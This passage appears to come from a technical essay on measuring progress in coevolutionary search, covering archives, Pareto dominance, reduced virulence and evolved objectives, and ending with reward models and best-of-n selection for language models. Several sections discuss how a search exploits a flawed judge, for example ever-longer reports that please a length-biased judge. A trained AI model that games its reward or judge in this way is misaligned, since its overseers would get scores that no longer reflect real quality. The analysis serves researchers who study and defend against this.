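Whitacre measures activity by how far the candidates move, in any direction. He interprets bursts of activity as new improvements, but his replacement rule also allows a candidate to get worse. Suppose a car scores 5 for speed and 5 for economy, or (5, 5), and its neighbours score (8, 2) and (8, 3). A mutant with (9, 3) dominates both neighbours, while its parent dominates neither, so the mutant replaces the parent. After a swap, the neighbours are (3, 4) and (2, 4). A new mutant with (4, 4) dominates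 both of them and replaces (9, 3), which dominates neither. Both replacements follow the rule, but the car has gone from (5, 5) to (4, 4), which is worse on both goals.

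## How can one tell whether the candidates are really improving?

In the car example, anyone can see the decline because speed and economy have fixed scales. Chess programs have no such scale, and a win rate against current rivals can't serve as one because of the Red Queen effect.

In *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on progress in evolution, Miconi (2007) argues that "better" has a clear meaning only relative to a common set of opponents and a rule for combining the results. A direct match between two candidates is not enough to show which is better. He imagines a candidate A that beats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. Z wins their match, but hardly anyone would want a search to return Z.

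### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress. In each, new candidates do better than their ancestors when both face the same set of opponents, but which opponents are in that set depends on the kind of progress.

- **Local progress** is improvement against the current opponents.
- **Historical progress** is improvement against all the opponents that the search has met so far.
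- **Global progress** is improvement against all possible opponents.

Selection directly produces only local progress. According to Miconi, early researchers often assumed that local progress would add up to historical progress, and that historical progress would amount to global progress. The cycles in the previous section refute the first assumption.

Testing candidates against past opponents can fail too. Suppose every opponent in a run has used the same chess opening, which only 10% of all possible opponents would use. An old program wins 60% of its games against players of that opening and 50% against everyone else. Its descendant wins 80% and 45%, respectively. The descendant has improved against the current opponents and every past one, but its win rate against all possible opponents has fallen from 51% to 48.5%.

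Miconi describes further evidence for this from an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots. In one version, each new robot faced only the current champion of the other population. In another, it also faced earlier champions. The second version produced steadier historical progress, but in some circumstances its robots lost to those from the first. This evidence is weaker than the chess example because both versions may have made some global progress.

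Ficici showed that historical progress guarantees global progress when the solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, but not when it is the highest average score. Miconi points out that the guarantee holds only if the search keeps every past opponent and continues to test against all of them, which soon becomes impractical.

A search can also make global progress without raising true value, because global progress still depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge always prefers the longer report, a search that produces longer and longer reports makes global progress, no matter how wrong the reports become.

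### Testing against past and future opponents

In Cliff and Miller's test, "current individual against ancestral opponents", the researcher saves the champion of each population in every generation. After the run, each champion plays the opposing champions of all earlier generations, and a coloured dot in a grid records each result. If the populations have improved steadily, late champions beat nearly all of these opponents. If the search has cycled, a champion may beat opponents from 10 and 50 generations ago but lose to those from 30 generations ago, and the grid shows diagonal stripes.

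Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also includes opponents from later generations, so the results form a full square grid, with each generation tested against every other. A candidate has not met these later opponents before, and Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, treat good results against them as an indication of global progress. Miconi is more cautious because the later opponents descend from the earlier ones. He compares the test to checking a classifier on the examples it was trained on. A very large improvement may still be some evidence of global progress, but a small one may not be.

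Testing each generation's champion against every generation's champion takes 250,000 contests for a run of 500 generations. Simulating 200,000 contests between Miconi's creatures took more than ten days. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon therefore used only every tenth champion, which cut the number of contests to 2,500. This hides short-lived changes but makes long-term trends easier to see.

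In their experiment, two creatures made of blocks compete for a cube, and the one closer to it at the end wins. In one run, the second population's champion at about generation 110 beat every sampled champion of the first population, including all the later ones. But another creature replaced it by getting a better margin against the current opponent. The first population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat this specialist, though the old champion would have beaten it, and from about generation 120 the second population was losing. The grid shows such a breakdown wherever a later champion loses to an opponent that an earlier champion of the same population beat.

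A simpler summary counts how many opponents each champion beats but doesn't record which ones. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), Stanley and Miikkulainen describe a strategy A that beats 499 of 500 opponents and a strategy B that beats 498, including A. The count ranks A above B even though B beats A. They propose a dominance tournament instead. The first champion starts a list, and a later champion joins it only by beating every champion already on it. This takes far fewer contests, and the list stops growing when a search only cycles through earlier strategies.

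However, the list can end with the wrong candidate. In the circle from the second section, A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but C has the highest true value. If C is the first champion and B the second, B joins the list by beating C. A can't join because it loses to C, so the list ends with B.

All these checks also look only at the champions. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, argue that this hides many failures in the rest of the population, and that the usual definition of a champion is arbitrary. They play every candidate of one generation against every test of another and average the results. For each saved generation of tests, they then compare the averages of newer candidates with that of the oldest saved ones, scoring +1 for higher, 0 for equal and −1 for lower. They do the same for the tests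 and average all the scores.

In a simulation of the intransitive number game, this measure closely followed true value. With two populations of 25, though, each pair of generations takes 625 games instead of one. The measure also reaches its maximum once the new generation beats the oldest one in every comparison, so it can't show further improvement.

### Opponents from independent runs

A better test of global progress uses opponents that evolved separately. Miconi and Channon call this cross-validation. They took two runs, each with two populations, and played the 50 champions sampled from each population against the 150 from the other three.

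In one population, several champions had beaten all the sampled opponents from their own run. Two of them also beat nearly all 150 opponents in the wider set, but others did much worse. In another population, some champions had perfect records within their run, while no champion in a population from the other run did. Yet after the first ten sampled generations, the population with the perfect records did much worse than the other one against the wider set, evidently because the opponents in its own run had been easier to beat.

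Nolfi and Pagliuca used a larger version of this test to compare four coevolutionary algorithms. They ran each algorithm ten times, then played all 40 champion predators against all 40 champion prey. On a scale where a quick capture scores close to 1 and no capture scores 0, the four algorithms' predators averaged 0.28, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.57. The algorithm that produced the best predators also produced the best prey.

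A candidate's average performance can hide specific weaknesses. One champion predator from the best algorithm was generally effective, but a certain prey could make it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

Independent runs can also share a weakness, especially if they use the same algorithm and simulator. The distant move that crashed opponents in five-in-a-row would beat any program from another run that stored its board in the same way. More runs help only if they produce different kinds of opponents, and the number of contests grows quickly. By Miconi's formula, comparing ten runs, with 50 champions sampled from each, takes about 125,000 contests in total.

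Comparing algorithms by the average performance of all their champions can mislead too. Miconi imagines one algorithm whose champions always beat half of all opponents, and another that starts badly but eventually beats everyone. If the second wins nothing for the first 60% of the run and everything afterwards, it averages 40% against the first's 50%, although its final champion is far better. He therefore compares champions only after both algorithms have used the same number of contests.

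### Checking every case

None of these tests measures true value directly, so it is hard to know how much to trust them. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, chose a problem small enough that they could measure true value. As in Pagie and Mitchell's task, a cellular automaton must decide whether a string contains more 1s or 0s, but the strings have 9 bits instead of 149. There are only 512 such strings, so Yo and de Jong could test each automaton's rule on all of them. A rule's true value, or objective fitness, was the share of strings it classified correctly.

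Their ordinary genetic algorithm tested 100 rules on all 512 strings in every generation, while the coevolutionary versions tested the same number of rules on an evolving set of 64 strings. They ran each version ten times for 200 generations. In every generation of the coevolutionary runs, they also calculated the objective fitness correlation, which is the correlation between the fitness that guided selection and the true value. It would be 1 if the two measures agreed perfectly, apart from a change of scale.

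The four coevolutionary versions calculated fitness differently, and two of them used distinctions. A string makes a distinction between two rules if one classifies it correctly and the other doesn't. If 50 of the 100 rules classify a string correctly, it makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 distinctions. A string that every rule gets wrong makes none, so this measure reduces the reward for tests that are too hard to be informative.

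| Method | How it calculates fitness | Rank by correlation with true value | Rank by best rule found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | A rule's share of strings classified correctly, or a string's share of rules defeated | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted score | The same, but harder strings and stronger rules count for more | 3 | 2–3 (tied) |
| Average informativeness | 70% average score, 30% number of distinctions | 2 | 2–3 (tied) |
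| Weighted informativeness | The same, but a distinction counts for more if few others make it | 1 | 1 |

The correlation started high in all four versions because the first strings were a random sample of all possible strings. It then fell as the strings evolved, and it was sometimes negative in single runs, meaning that rules with higher fitness tended to have lower true value. Yo and de Jong plot the correlations as curves and use significance tests to rank the methods. Weighted informativeness stayed clearly ahead, while the other three curves fluctuated too much to separate by eye.

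All four coevolutionary versions found better rules than the ordinary algorithm for the same number of tests, especially early on. Weighted informativeness kept up with the ordinary algorithm generation by generation while using an eighth of the tests. So on this problem, selecting on the exact true value was not the best use of a limited number of tests.

The ranking is less certain than the p-values suggest, some of which are below 10⁻⁶⁰. The tests treat each generation as a separate observation, but successive generations share many rules, and each version was run only ten times. A higher correlation also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. With 11-bit strings, the correlation separated the two methods that use distinctions from the two that don't, but the best rules found by average score, weighted score and average informativeness were about equally good.

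Giving rules credit for distinctions can also make an imperfect rule score higher than a perfect one. A rule makes a distinction between two strings if it gets one right and the other wrong, so a perfect rule makes none. Under average informativeness, a perfect rule would score 0.70, while a rule that gets 80% of the strings right would score 0.75 if the rule that makes the most distinctions in the population got half of them right.

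Yo and de Jong also tried a problem in which programs had to decide whether a string of six bits contains an odd number of 1s. Weighted informativeness was again the best of the four, but the ordinary genetic algorithm beat them all, and the correlations showed no clear pattern. They suggest that the same settings may not suit both populations when the candidates are programs and the tests are strings. They also note that the first programs were deliberately small, so they were not a random sample of all programs.

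### If a better measure exists, why not select on it?

Often there is no outside measure of the candidates' quality, which makes coevolution a natural choice for games, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out. But anyone who can run the checks above has at least a partial outside measure, and it seems wasteful to use it only for monitoring.

A measure that is practical to use once every hundred generations may take far too much computation to use on every candidate in every generation. Hillis could check a finished sorting network on all 65,536 sequences, but his search held 65,536 networks, so testing them all completely would have taken over four billion tests per generation.

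A measure loses information when a search selects on it. Suppose 20% of a search's candidates are good, and a separate check passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If the researcher reruns the search from scratch until a candidate passes, that candidate is good with probability 18/26, or 69%, because 100 runs would yield on average 18 good candidates that pass and 8 bad ones.

The check was informative only because nothing in the search had adapted to it. If the search selects on the check as well, and a bad candidate needs only a small mutation to pass, the search may turn bad candidates that fail into bad candidates that pass. In the worst case, every candidate passes and still only 20% are good.

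This argument assumes that selecting on the check doesn't make more candidates good. The general rule is

odds that a passing candidate is good = odds before the check × (pass rate of good candidates / pass rate of bad candidates).

Before the check, the odds that a candidate is good are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the check is kept out of selection, its ratio stays at 9, and a pass raises the odds to 2.25, the same 69% as before. Selecting on the check may reduce the ratio to 1, but it may also raise the share of good candidates. If that share rises to 80%, the odds are 4, so selecting on the check gives the better result even though the check no longer helps tell good candidates from bad ones.

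The choice of measure depends on whether the search can score well more easily by improving the candidates or by exploiting the measure. This can change during a run. A measure may steer the search towards good designs early on, because the candidates are too simple to exploit it, but mostly reward exploits later. A researcher could then select on that measure early and rely on a different one at the end.

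Holding a check back also works badly when good candidates are rare. If one candidate in a thousand is good, a candidate that passes the same check still has only about a 0.9% chance of being good. A random network would almost never pass Hillis's sorting tests, so it would make no sense to draw networks at random until one passes. Selecting on the tests makes good networks common enough to find.

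### When checking becomes selecting

A researcher can select on a check without ever putting it into the algorithm. Suppose half of all runs produce a candidate that passes, and 1% produce an exploit that always passes with the highest score. If the researcher accepts the first candidate that passes, it is an exploit with probability 2%, however many runs it takes. But if the researcher does 100 runs and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, the probability is 63%, as in the earlier calculation with 1% exploits, because this choice is a tournament of 100 that takes place outside the algorithm.

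Even without exploits, the highest score exaggerates quality, as it did for the paper plane with the longest throw. If 20 equally good programs each play 100 validation games and each game is a coin toss, the top scorer will win about 59% of its games on average.

Accepting the first candidate that passes is not always safe either, because the runs are rarely independent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the method produces good candidates half the time and a 50% chance that it never does, and uses the check that passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If the first candidate passes, there is a 75% chance that it is good. If the first five fail and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is good is only about 19%. The failures suggest that the method doesn't work, and a method that doesn't work will still eventually produce a candidate that passes.

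Researchers also adjust the search between attempts, for example by changing the mutation rate, patching a loophole or going back to an earlier generation, and they keep the changes that lead to a pass. The check then guides the search through the researcher, although more slowly than if every candidate faced it. Changing the method in response to a check can be worthwhile, because a failure may reveal that the method needs replacing. But later passes are weaker evidence of improvement, since the researcher has been adapting the method to the check.

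The best of Nolfi and Pagliuca's four algorithms also tests candidates against opponents they did not evolve against. It keeps 80 candidates on each side. Every 20 generations it picks ten, evolves copies of them against ten chosen opponents, and then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. Copies that outperform the worst of the 80 candidates replace them. The other 70 opponents initially provide a check on whether the copies have improved only against the chosen ten, but they also help decide which candidates survive, so the search can adapt to them over time.

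The algorithm's success suggests that selecting candidates by such a check can be worthwhile. To demonstrate that success, however, Nolfi and Pagliuca needed opponents that had played no part in choosing the candidates, so they used champions from separate runs. If they had used those results to adjust the algorithm and run it again, they would have needed new opponents for the next test.

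## Which changes to the search reduce these failures, and what do they leave unsolved?

Most remedies for failed coevolution change which opponents a candidate meets or how much each result counts. A remedy for one failure, such as forgetting, may do little about another, such as disengagement.

### Past champions as opponents

A population forgets a skill when the opponents that required it disappear from the pool. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame brings those opponents back. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe it as the first archive method in coevolution. It adds two steps to each generation:

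1. The algorithm copies the best member of each population into an archive.
2. It scores candidates on games against the opposing archive as well as against current opponents.

A chess program that can no longer answer an old opening now loses to the archived programs that play that opening, even if no current opponent plays it.

The archive of past champions keeps growing, so playing all of them takes more games each generation. If 50 candidates play every past champion, a run of 500 generations takes about 6.3 million archive games, compared with 375,000 games if each candidate plays only 15 current opponents. Drawing ten past champions at random keeps the number of archive games per generation fixed, but if only 1% of the archive exposes a weakness, ten draws will include none of those champions about 90% of the time.

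According to *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm*, Rosin and Belew found that a four-pile version of Nim, a game of taking counters from piles, was difficult for coevolution, although its strategies are simple to represent. Nim is intransitive, meaning that strategies can beat each other in a cycle, and an archive doesn't remove cycles from a game.

In the second section's example, A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, while C has the highest true value. Suppose the search uses a procedure game theorists call fictitious play, in which each new champion is the candidate that does best against all past champions together. Suppose also that the current champion stays if there is a tie. If A is champion first, C takes over for three generations, until the archive of past champions holds enough Cs for B to do better. B then stays for six generations, A for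 nine and C for twelve. The archive approaches equal shares of A, B and C, which is the minimax equilibrium, but the champion keeps cycling, more and more slowly. A user who stops the search and takes the current champion may still get A, the worst of the three.

Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that their basic coevolutionary algorithm cycled in rock-paper-scissors experiments and kept cycling after they added a hall of fame.

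### What goes into the archive

Nolfi and Pagliuca's comparison of four algorithms, from the previous section, shows how much the choice of opponents matters. Every run had the same budget of 75 billion simulated steps. The final robots did steadily better against older opponents, and the last column of the table shows how far back that trend held.

| Method | Opponents | Average score of its predators | Steady improvement over |
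|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Ten random past champions | 0.28 | Last 40% of the run |
| Maxsolve* | The same, but the archive holds at most 25,000 and drops inferior opponents | 0.34 | Last 40% |
| Archive* | Ten random champions from an archive that ten separate populations fill | 0.42 | Last 30% (predators) or 50% (prey) |
| Generalist | Ten strong current opponents, with the other 70 as a check | 0.57 | Whole run |

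Archive is a hall of fame that leaves out the games against current opponents. Removing inferior opponents from it made no significant difference, but filling it from ten populations did. The best method, Generalist, kept no archive. This suggests variety among the opponents matters more than their age. But Generalist also checks changes against the wider group, so the experiment doesn't show which of these features made it better. The experiment also covers only one task.

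### A growing history of programs

A more direct test of memory comes from Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*. They used Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with one warrior.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies existing ones.
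3. The algorithm scores each one in battles against the previous champions, with credit for surviving and for outlasting the others.
4. It sorts the warriors into groups by how much memory they use and how many processes they start, and keeps the best of each group as material for further changes.
5. After many such changes, the best warrior becomes the new champion, and the next round begins.

With only one round, the search has a fixed opponent and overspecialises. Kumar and colleagues ran it once against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

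They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Raising that number from one to ten reduced the number of three-way cycles among champions by 77%. Counting cycles is close to measuring what the search selected for, because there would be no cycles if every champion beat all the earlier ones.

Results against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not trained against are better evidence. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of these warriors, but this happened with every length of history, including a single past champion. A long history therefore can't be the only cause. Later champions also came from more search, since each round started from earlier champions.

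Champions from separate runs also became slightly more alike in behaviour, though not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, such as eyes evolving separately in insects and mammals. This similarity may be a good sign, but it also makes opponents from independent runs less useful for finding a weakness that the runs share.

### Each opponent as a separate goal

An archive can contain the right opponent and still have no effect if the search uses only the average result. Suppose three chess programs each play three attackers and one endgame specialist.

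| Program | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Endgame specialist | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Win | Win | Win | Loss | 75% |
| Y | Win | Win | Loss | Loss | 50% |
| Z | Loss | Loss | Loss | Win | 25% |

A search that keeps the two programs with the highest win rates keeps X and Y and discards Z, the only program that can beat the endgame specialist. Pareto coevolution instead treats the result against each opponent as a separate goal. X dominates Y because it does at least as well against every opponent and better against one. Neither X nor Y dominates Z. The search therefore discards Y and keeps X and Z, and crossover may later combine their strengths.

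Dominance becomes rare as the number of opponents grows. If every result were an independent coin toss, one program would dominate the other in about 11% of pairs with ten opponents, but in only about one pair in a million with 50. Selection can then eliminate almost no candidates.

In the circle of A, B and C, no candidate dominates another, because each does best against a different opponent. Pareto coevolution would therefore keep C without ever preferring it to A.

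### Ideal evaluation

Dominance over a set of tests is useful only if it agrees with the real goals. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), de Jong and Pollack prove that it can agree exactly. They assume a candidate's quality consists of several objectives that the search can't observe. An ideal evaluation would prefer a to b exactly when a dominates b on those objectives.

Their proof requires that a is better than b on at least one objective if and only if a does better than b on some possible test. Every real advantage then shows up on some test, and every advantage a test shows is real.

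A set of tests is complete for the current candidates if it makes every distinction that any possible test could make. So if candidate a does better than candidate b on some possible test, it also does better on at least one test in the set. With a complete set, dominance on the tests is the same as dominance on the objectives.

To see why, suppose a dominates b on a complete set of tests. If b were better on some objective, some possible test would favour b, so the set would contain a test that also favours b. This contradicts a's dominance, so a is at least as good as b on every objective. At least one test favours a, so a is also better on at least one objective. The proof in the other direction is similar.

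A complete set need not be large. It needs at most one test for each ordered pair of candidates, so 9,900 tests are enough for 100 candidates, even if there are billions of possible tests. Finding those tests is a search problem of its own. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm, DELPHI, approximates a complete set by evolving the tests:

1. Mutation adds 50 new candidates to the existing 50, and 50 new tests to the existing 50.
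2. Every candidate takes every test, which gives 10,000 results.
3. A new candidate replaces an old one only if it dominates it.
4. A new test replaces its parent only if it makes all the parent's distinctions and at least one more.

They tried it on variants of the number games, where the aim was to raise all of a candidate's numbers. In the hardest variant, candidates had five numbers, and each test checked only one of them. Mutation made the task harder, because 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by a larger amount. Over 100 runs, only methods that used the fourth rule kept raising the lowest number. The other methods neglected some of the numbers, and their candidates even got worse.

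The strict rules were necessary because, in preliminary experiments, de Jong and Pollack found that keeping every non-dominated candidate could make the population worse. But under these rules, a candidate that does slightly worse on one test but much better on another can't replace its rival.

Intransitive games can violate the assumption behind the proof. In the circle, A gets a better result than C against B, although C has the higher true value. If true value is the only objective, that test shows an advantage that isn't real. Cycles have also caused problems in practice. When Shi and colleagues used a Pareto rule in rock-paper-scissors, the population lost its variety and stagnated. Nolfi and Pagliuca changed the original MaxSolve algorithm because its dominance rule suits only transitive problems.

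### Less reward for winning too often

Neither archives nor dominance rules help much if the opponents are so strong that every candidate loses. Cartlidge and Bullock's reduced virulence addresses this by changing how the search rewards the opponents, which they call parasites, as Hillis did. A parasite that wins a share x of its games receives the fitness

f = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The search then selects parasites on f instead of x. The fitness is highest when x equals v.

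| Parasite's win rate | Fitness if v = 1 | Fitness if v = 0.75 | Fitness if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

With v = 1, parasites rank the same as under ordinary scoring. With v = 0.5, parasites that win half their games get the highest fitness, and one that wins every game gets zero. This keeps the tests easy enough for candidates to pass some of them. It can prevent disengagement but can't reverse it, because once every parasite wins every game, they all get the same fitness whatever v is.

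The right value of v depends on how much easier the game is for the parasites, which researchers rarely know in advance. A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA), adjusts v during the run, lowering it when a population wins more than 56% of its games on average and raising it when the population wins less. AVA uses a faster rule for the first few generations. After that, with the recommended settings, a population that keeps winning 90% of its games takes about 120 generations to go from v = 1 to v = 0.5. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that AVA has produced good sorting networks and maze-solving programs with much less computation than a Pareto archive.

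Reduced virulence makes sense when the parasites are only tests. If both populations are chess programs and the user wants the best player from either, reduced virulence may discard that player.

### Substitution of the fittest

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own remedy for disengagement has no settings to adjust. In every generation, it does the following:

1. It calculates each population's average win rate. The gap between the two averages, δ, is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one population wins every game.
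2. If δ has grown since the last generation, it calculates a number of substitutions, κ = n × δ^(1/δ), where n is the population size.
3. In the losing population, copies of the best κ members replace the worst κ, and every member's score rises by δ, up to a maximum of 1.
4. In the winning population, copies of the worst κ members replace the best κ, and every score falls by δ, down to a minimum of 0.
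5. Selection and mutation continue as usual.

Suppose each side has 25 members and the parasites win 90% of the games. Then δ = 0.8 and κ = 19. The best 19 and worst 19 parasites overlap, so in effect the six worst replace the six best.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the method with AVA on a version of the one-number game. Each candidate was a string of 100 bits, and the one with more 1s won. They tested 50 combinations of mutation biases, each more favourable to one side than to the other, and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 generations.

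| Number of combinations, out of 50, in which | Substitution | AVA |
|---|---|---|
| the populations stayed engaged in all 50 runs | 38 | 12 |
| they stayed engaged in at least 40 runs | 49 | 42 |
| a candidate reached 100 ones in at least 40 runs | 20 | 21 |
| the best candidate averaged at least 90 ones | 35 | 36 |

Substitution was clearly better at keeping the populations engaged, but it didn't produce better candidates. One reason is that AVA often lost engagement only after the candidates had reached the maximum, when it no longer mattered. Another may be that replacing the winning side's best members with its worst undoes progress that the other side could have learned from. When mutation strongly favoured the parasites, AVA's candidates came closer to the maximum than substitution's did.

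The comparison is slightly unfair to AVA, whose designers calibrated it for a narrower range of mutation biases and shorter runs. Substitution has no effect once δ reaches 1, because replacing all 25 members with the same 25 leaves the population unchanged. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge warn that substitution could itself cause disengagement in more realistic problems, because it suddenly removes leading parasites.

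### A reference opponent that changes slowly

Shi and colleagues stabilise the search by giving each side one long-lived reference opponent, which they call a marker gene. Their method has three parts:

1. A candidate's score is a weighted average of its result against the marker and its average result against a random sample of current opponents. The marker normally counts for 90%, but its weight falls towards 50% for a candidate that does well against the marker and badly against the sample.
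2. The search considers a new marker only after a quarter of the candidates have scored above a threshold for several generations in a row. The new marker must itself have survived for several generations.
3. A controller adjusts the threshold during the run, using a rough estimate of whether the populations are settling down or moving apart. This estimate of "divergence" gives the method its name, divergence-driven control.

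The full method uses an archive of earlier markers because its search draws a fresh set of candidates every generation. Shi and colleagues measured how far the resulting strategies were from the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. With the usual three options, the distance fell by over 99%, while the same search without markers moved slightly away from equilibrium. With 100 options, the distance fell by about 62%, and none of the six other methods ended closer. With 1,000 options, it fell by only about 4%, and PSRO, which repeatedly computes good replies to mixtures of earlier strategies, ended about ten times closer.

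They also tested games in which two players gain by coordinating. Their method succeeded, but so did the search without markers, so those results don't show that the markers helped. The rock-paper-scissors results show that a search can damp its cycles, at least with a moderate number of options. But the search reaches the equilibrium, which in the circle of A, B and C has a lower true value than C alone.

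### Evolving the measure itself

The remedies so far leave the judge unchanged. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, try to evolve a better measure alongside the candidates. Their example is a robot that must find its way through a maze. Scoring robots by their distance from the goal fails, because a dead end just behind the goal's wall gets a good score. SAFE keeps 200 robot controllers and 200 objective functions, and each generation goes as follows:

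1. It runs every robot and records its final distance from the goal, d, and its novelty, which is how far its final position lies from the nearest final positions of other robots.
2. Each objective function consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, a and b, and gives a robot the score a/d + b × novelty.
3. A robot's fitness is the highest score that any of the 200 functions gives it.
4. An objective function's fitness is how much its own a and b differ from those of other functions.

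Sipper and colleagues ran each method 500 times on two mazes and counted the runs in which a robot reached the goal.

| Search | Successes, maze 1 | Successes, maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Distance and novelty with fixed, equal weights | 307 | 17 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |

SAFE clearly beat the distance score, but its advantage over novelty alone was small enough to be due to chance. It did about as well as fixed weights, which need no second population.

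The algorithm's rules suggest why. Both parts of the score are positive, so a function with higher a and b gives every robot a higher score. Since each robot keeps its highest score, the functions that determine the scores are always those with a and b near 1. In maze 1, a and b averaged 0.85 and 0.99 in the successful functions. Sipper and colleagues interpret this as evolution finding a balance between distance and novelty, but taking the maximum would push both numbers up whether or not that balance was good.

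SAFE doesn't reward an objective function for leading robots to the goal. The search stays connected to the goal because the designers include the distance to it in every function and stop the run when a robot gets close enough. When Sipper and colleagues tried rewarding functions whose scores agreed with that distance, the robots got stuck in dead ends again. If people can't measure how close a candidate is to the goal, as with the quality of a written answer, evolving a second population doesn't provide that measurement.

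### When the judge prefers the wrong thing

Better opponents make a win rate a more accurate summary of the judge's preferences, but how much this helps depends on the judge. The table gives the correlation between true value and win rate when each candidate plays random opponents. It compares a perfect judge with the earlier judge that prefers the candidate with the higher V + S, where V is true value and S is an irrelevant feature that varies just as much.

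| Opponents per candidate | Perfect judge | Judge that prefers higher V + S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The first 15 opponents help with both judges because they reduce the effect of luck. Adding more barely changes the flawed judge's figure, and no archive can raise it above 0.69, because even a win rate against every possible opponent would reward S as much as V.

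The proof about ideal evaluation has the same limit. If the judge always prefers the longer report, every test reveals differences in length and none in accuracy. The proof's assumption then holds with length as the hidden objective, so a complete set of tests would rank the reports perfectly by length, and nothing in the results would show that length was not the goal.

Some exploits work only against certain opponents, and a better pool of opponents can expose those. In the five-in-a-row contest, an archive with enough programs that stored the board differently would have selected against the crash trick. But if a flaw in the judge lets an exploit beat every ordinary candidate, adding ordinary opponents can't expose it.

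An archive such as a hall of fame can even make that situation worse, because it keeps an exploit as an opponent, and new candidates score better if they can beat it. In an ordinary search, a mutation may break the exploit, and better candidates may then recover. With the judge of reports, the longest report so far stays in the archive, and the surest way to beat it is to write a longer one.

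## What happens when language models are trained or chosen by pairwise preference?

The judge that always prefers the longer report exaggerates a real fault. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, lists a bias towards wordy answers among the documented faults of language models that act as judges. Such faults matter because developers train language models on verdicts about which of two answers is better. The usual procedure has three steps:

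1. A language model writes several answers to each of many prompts (questions or instructions), and a person or another model says which of two answers is better.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r.
3. They train the language model to write answers that score well. Alternatively, they leave it unchanged, let it write n answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

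Best-of-n is a single tournament of size n. Training is more like a genetic algorithm, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and then draws new answers from the updated model.

### Turning verdicts into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

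Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most likely. If every answer has its own adjustable score, the fitted scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

Such scores can't represent preferences that form a circle. In the second section's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and C has the highest true value. If people compare each pair 100 times, every candidate wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. All three then get the same score, and the model predicts 50% for pairs that split 90 to 10. If people compare A and B 200 times and the other pairs 100 times, A scores about 0.33, C scores 0 and B scores −0.33. A is the worst candidate, and it leads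 only because people compared it more often with B, which it usually beats.

Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer a short answer and 49 prefer a long one. The fitted gap between the two scores is log(51/49) = 0.04, the same as if every rater were almost indifferent. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling error alone can create such a gap, and that a model trained to maximise the score will then give one kind of answer almost every time, whatever the other raters prefer. Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains the language model on the verdicts without a separate reward model. It has the same weakness because its derivation assumes that such scores exist.

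Swamy and colleagues also prove that maximising a fitted score need not lead to the minimax equilibrium, the mixture that no candidate beats on average. Starting from equal shares of three candidates, maximisation can end only with one candidate, an even mixture of two, or equal shares of all three, so it can't reach an equilibrium such as the 47% P, 6% Q and 47% R in the second section. Missing the equilibrium is an advantage in that example, because with equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores put the candidates in the same correct order as Borda's rule.

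### Over-optimisation

Researchers usually measure selection pressure on a language model by how far it has moved from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written K here. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the changed model's probability of giving an answer to the original model's, averaged over the changed model's answers. For best-of-n, the conventional formula is K = log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. This gives 0.6 for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.0 for n = 8,192.

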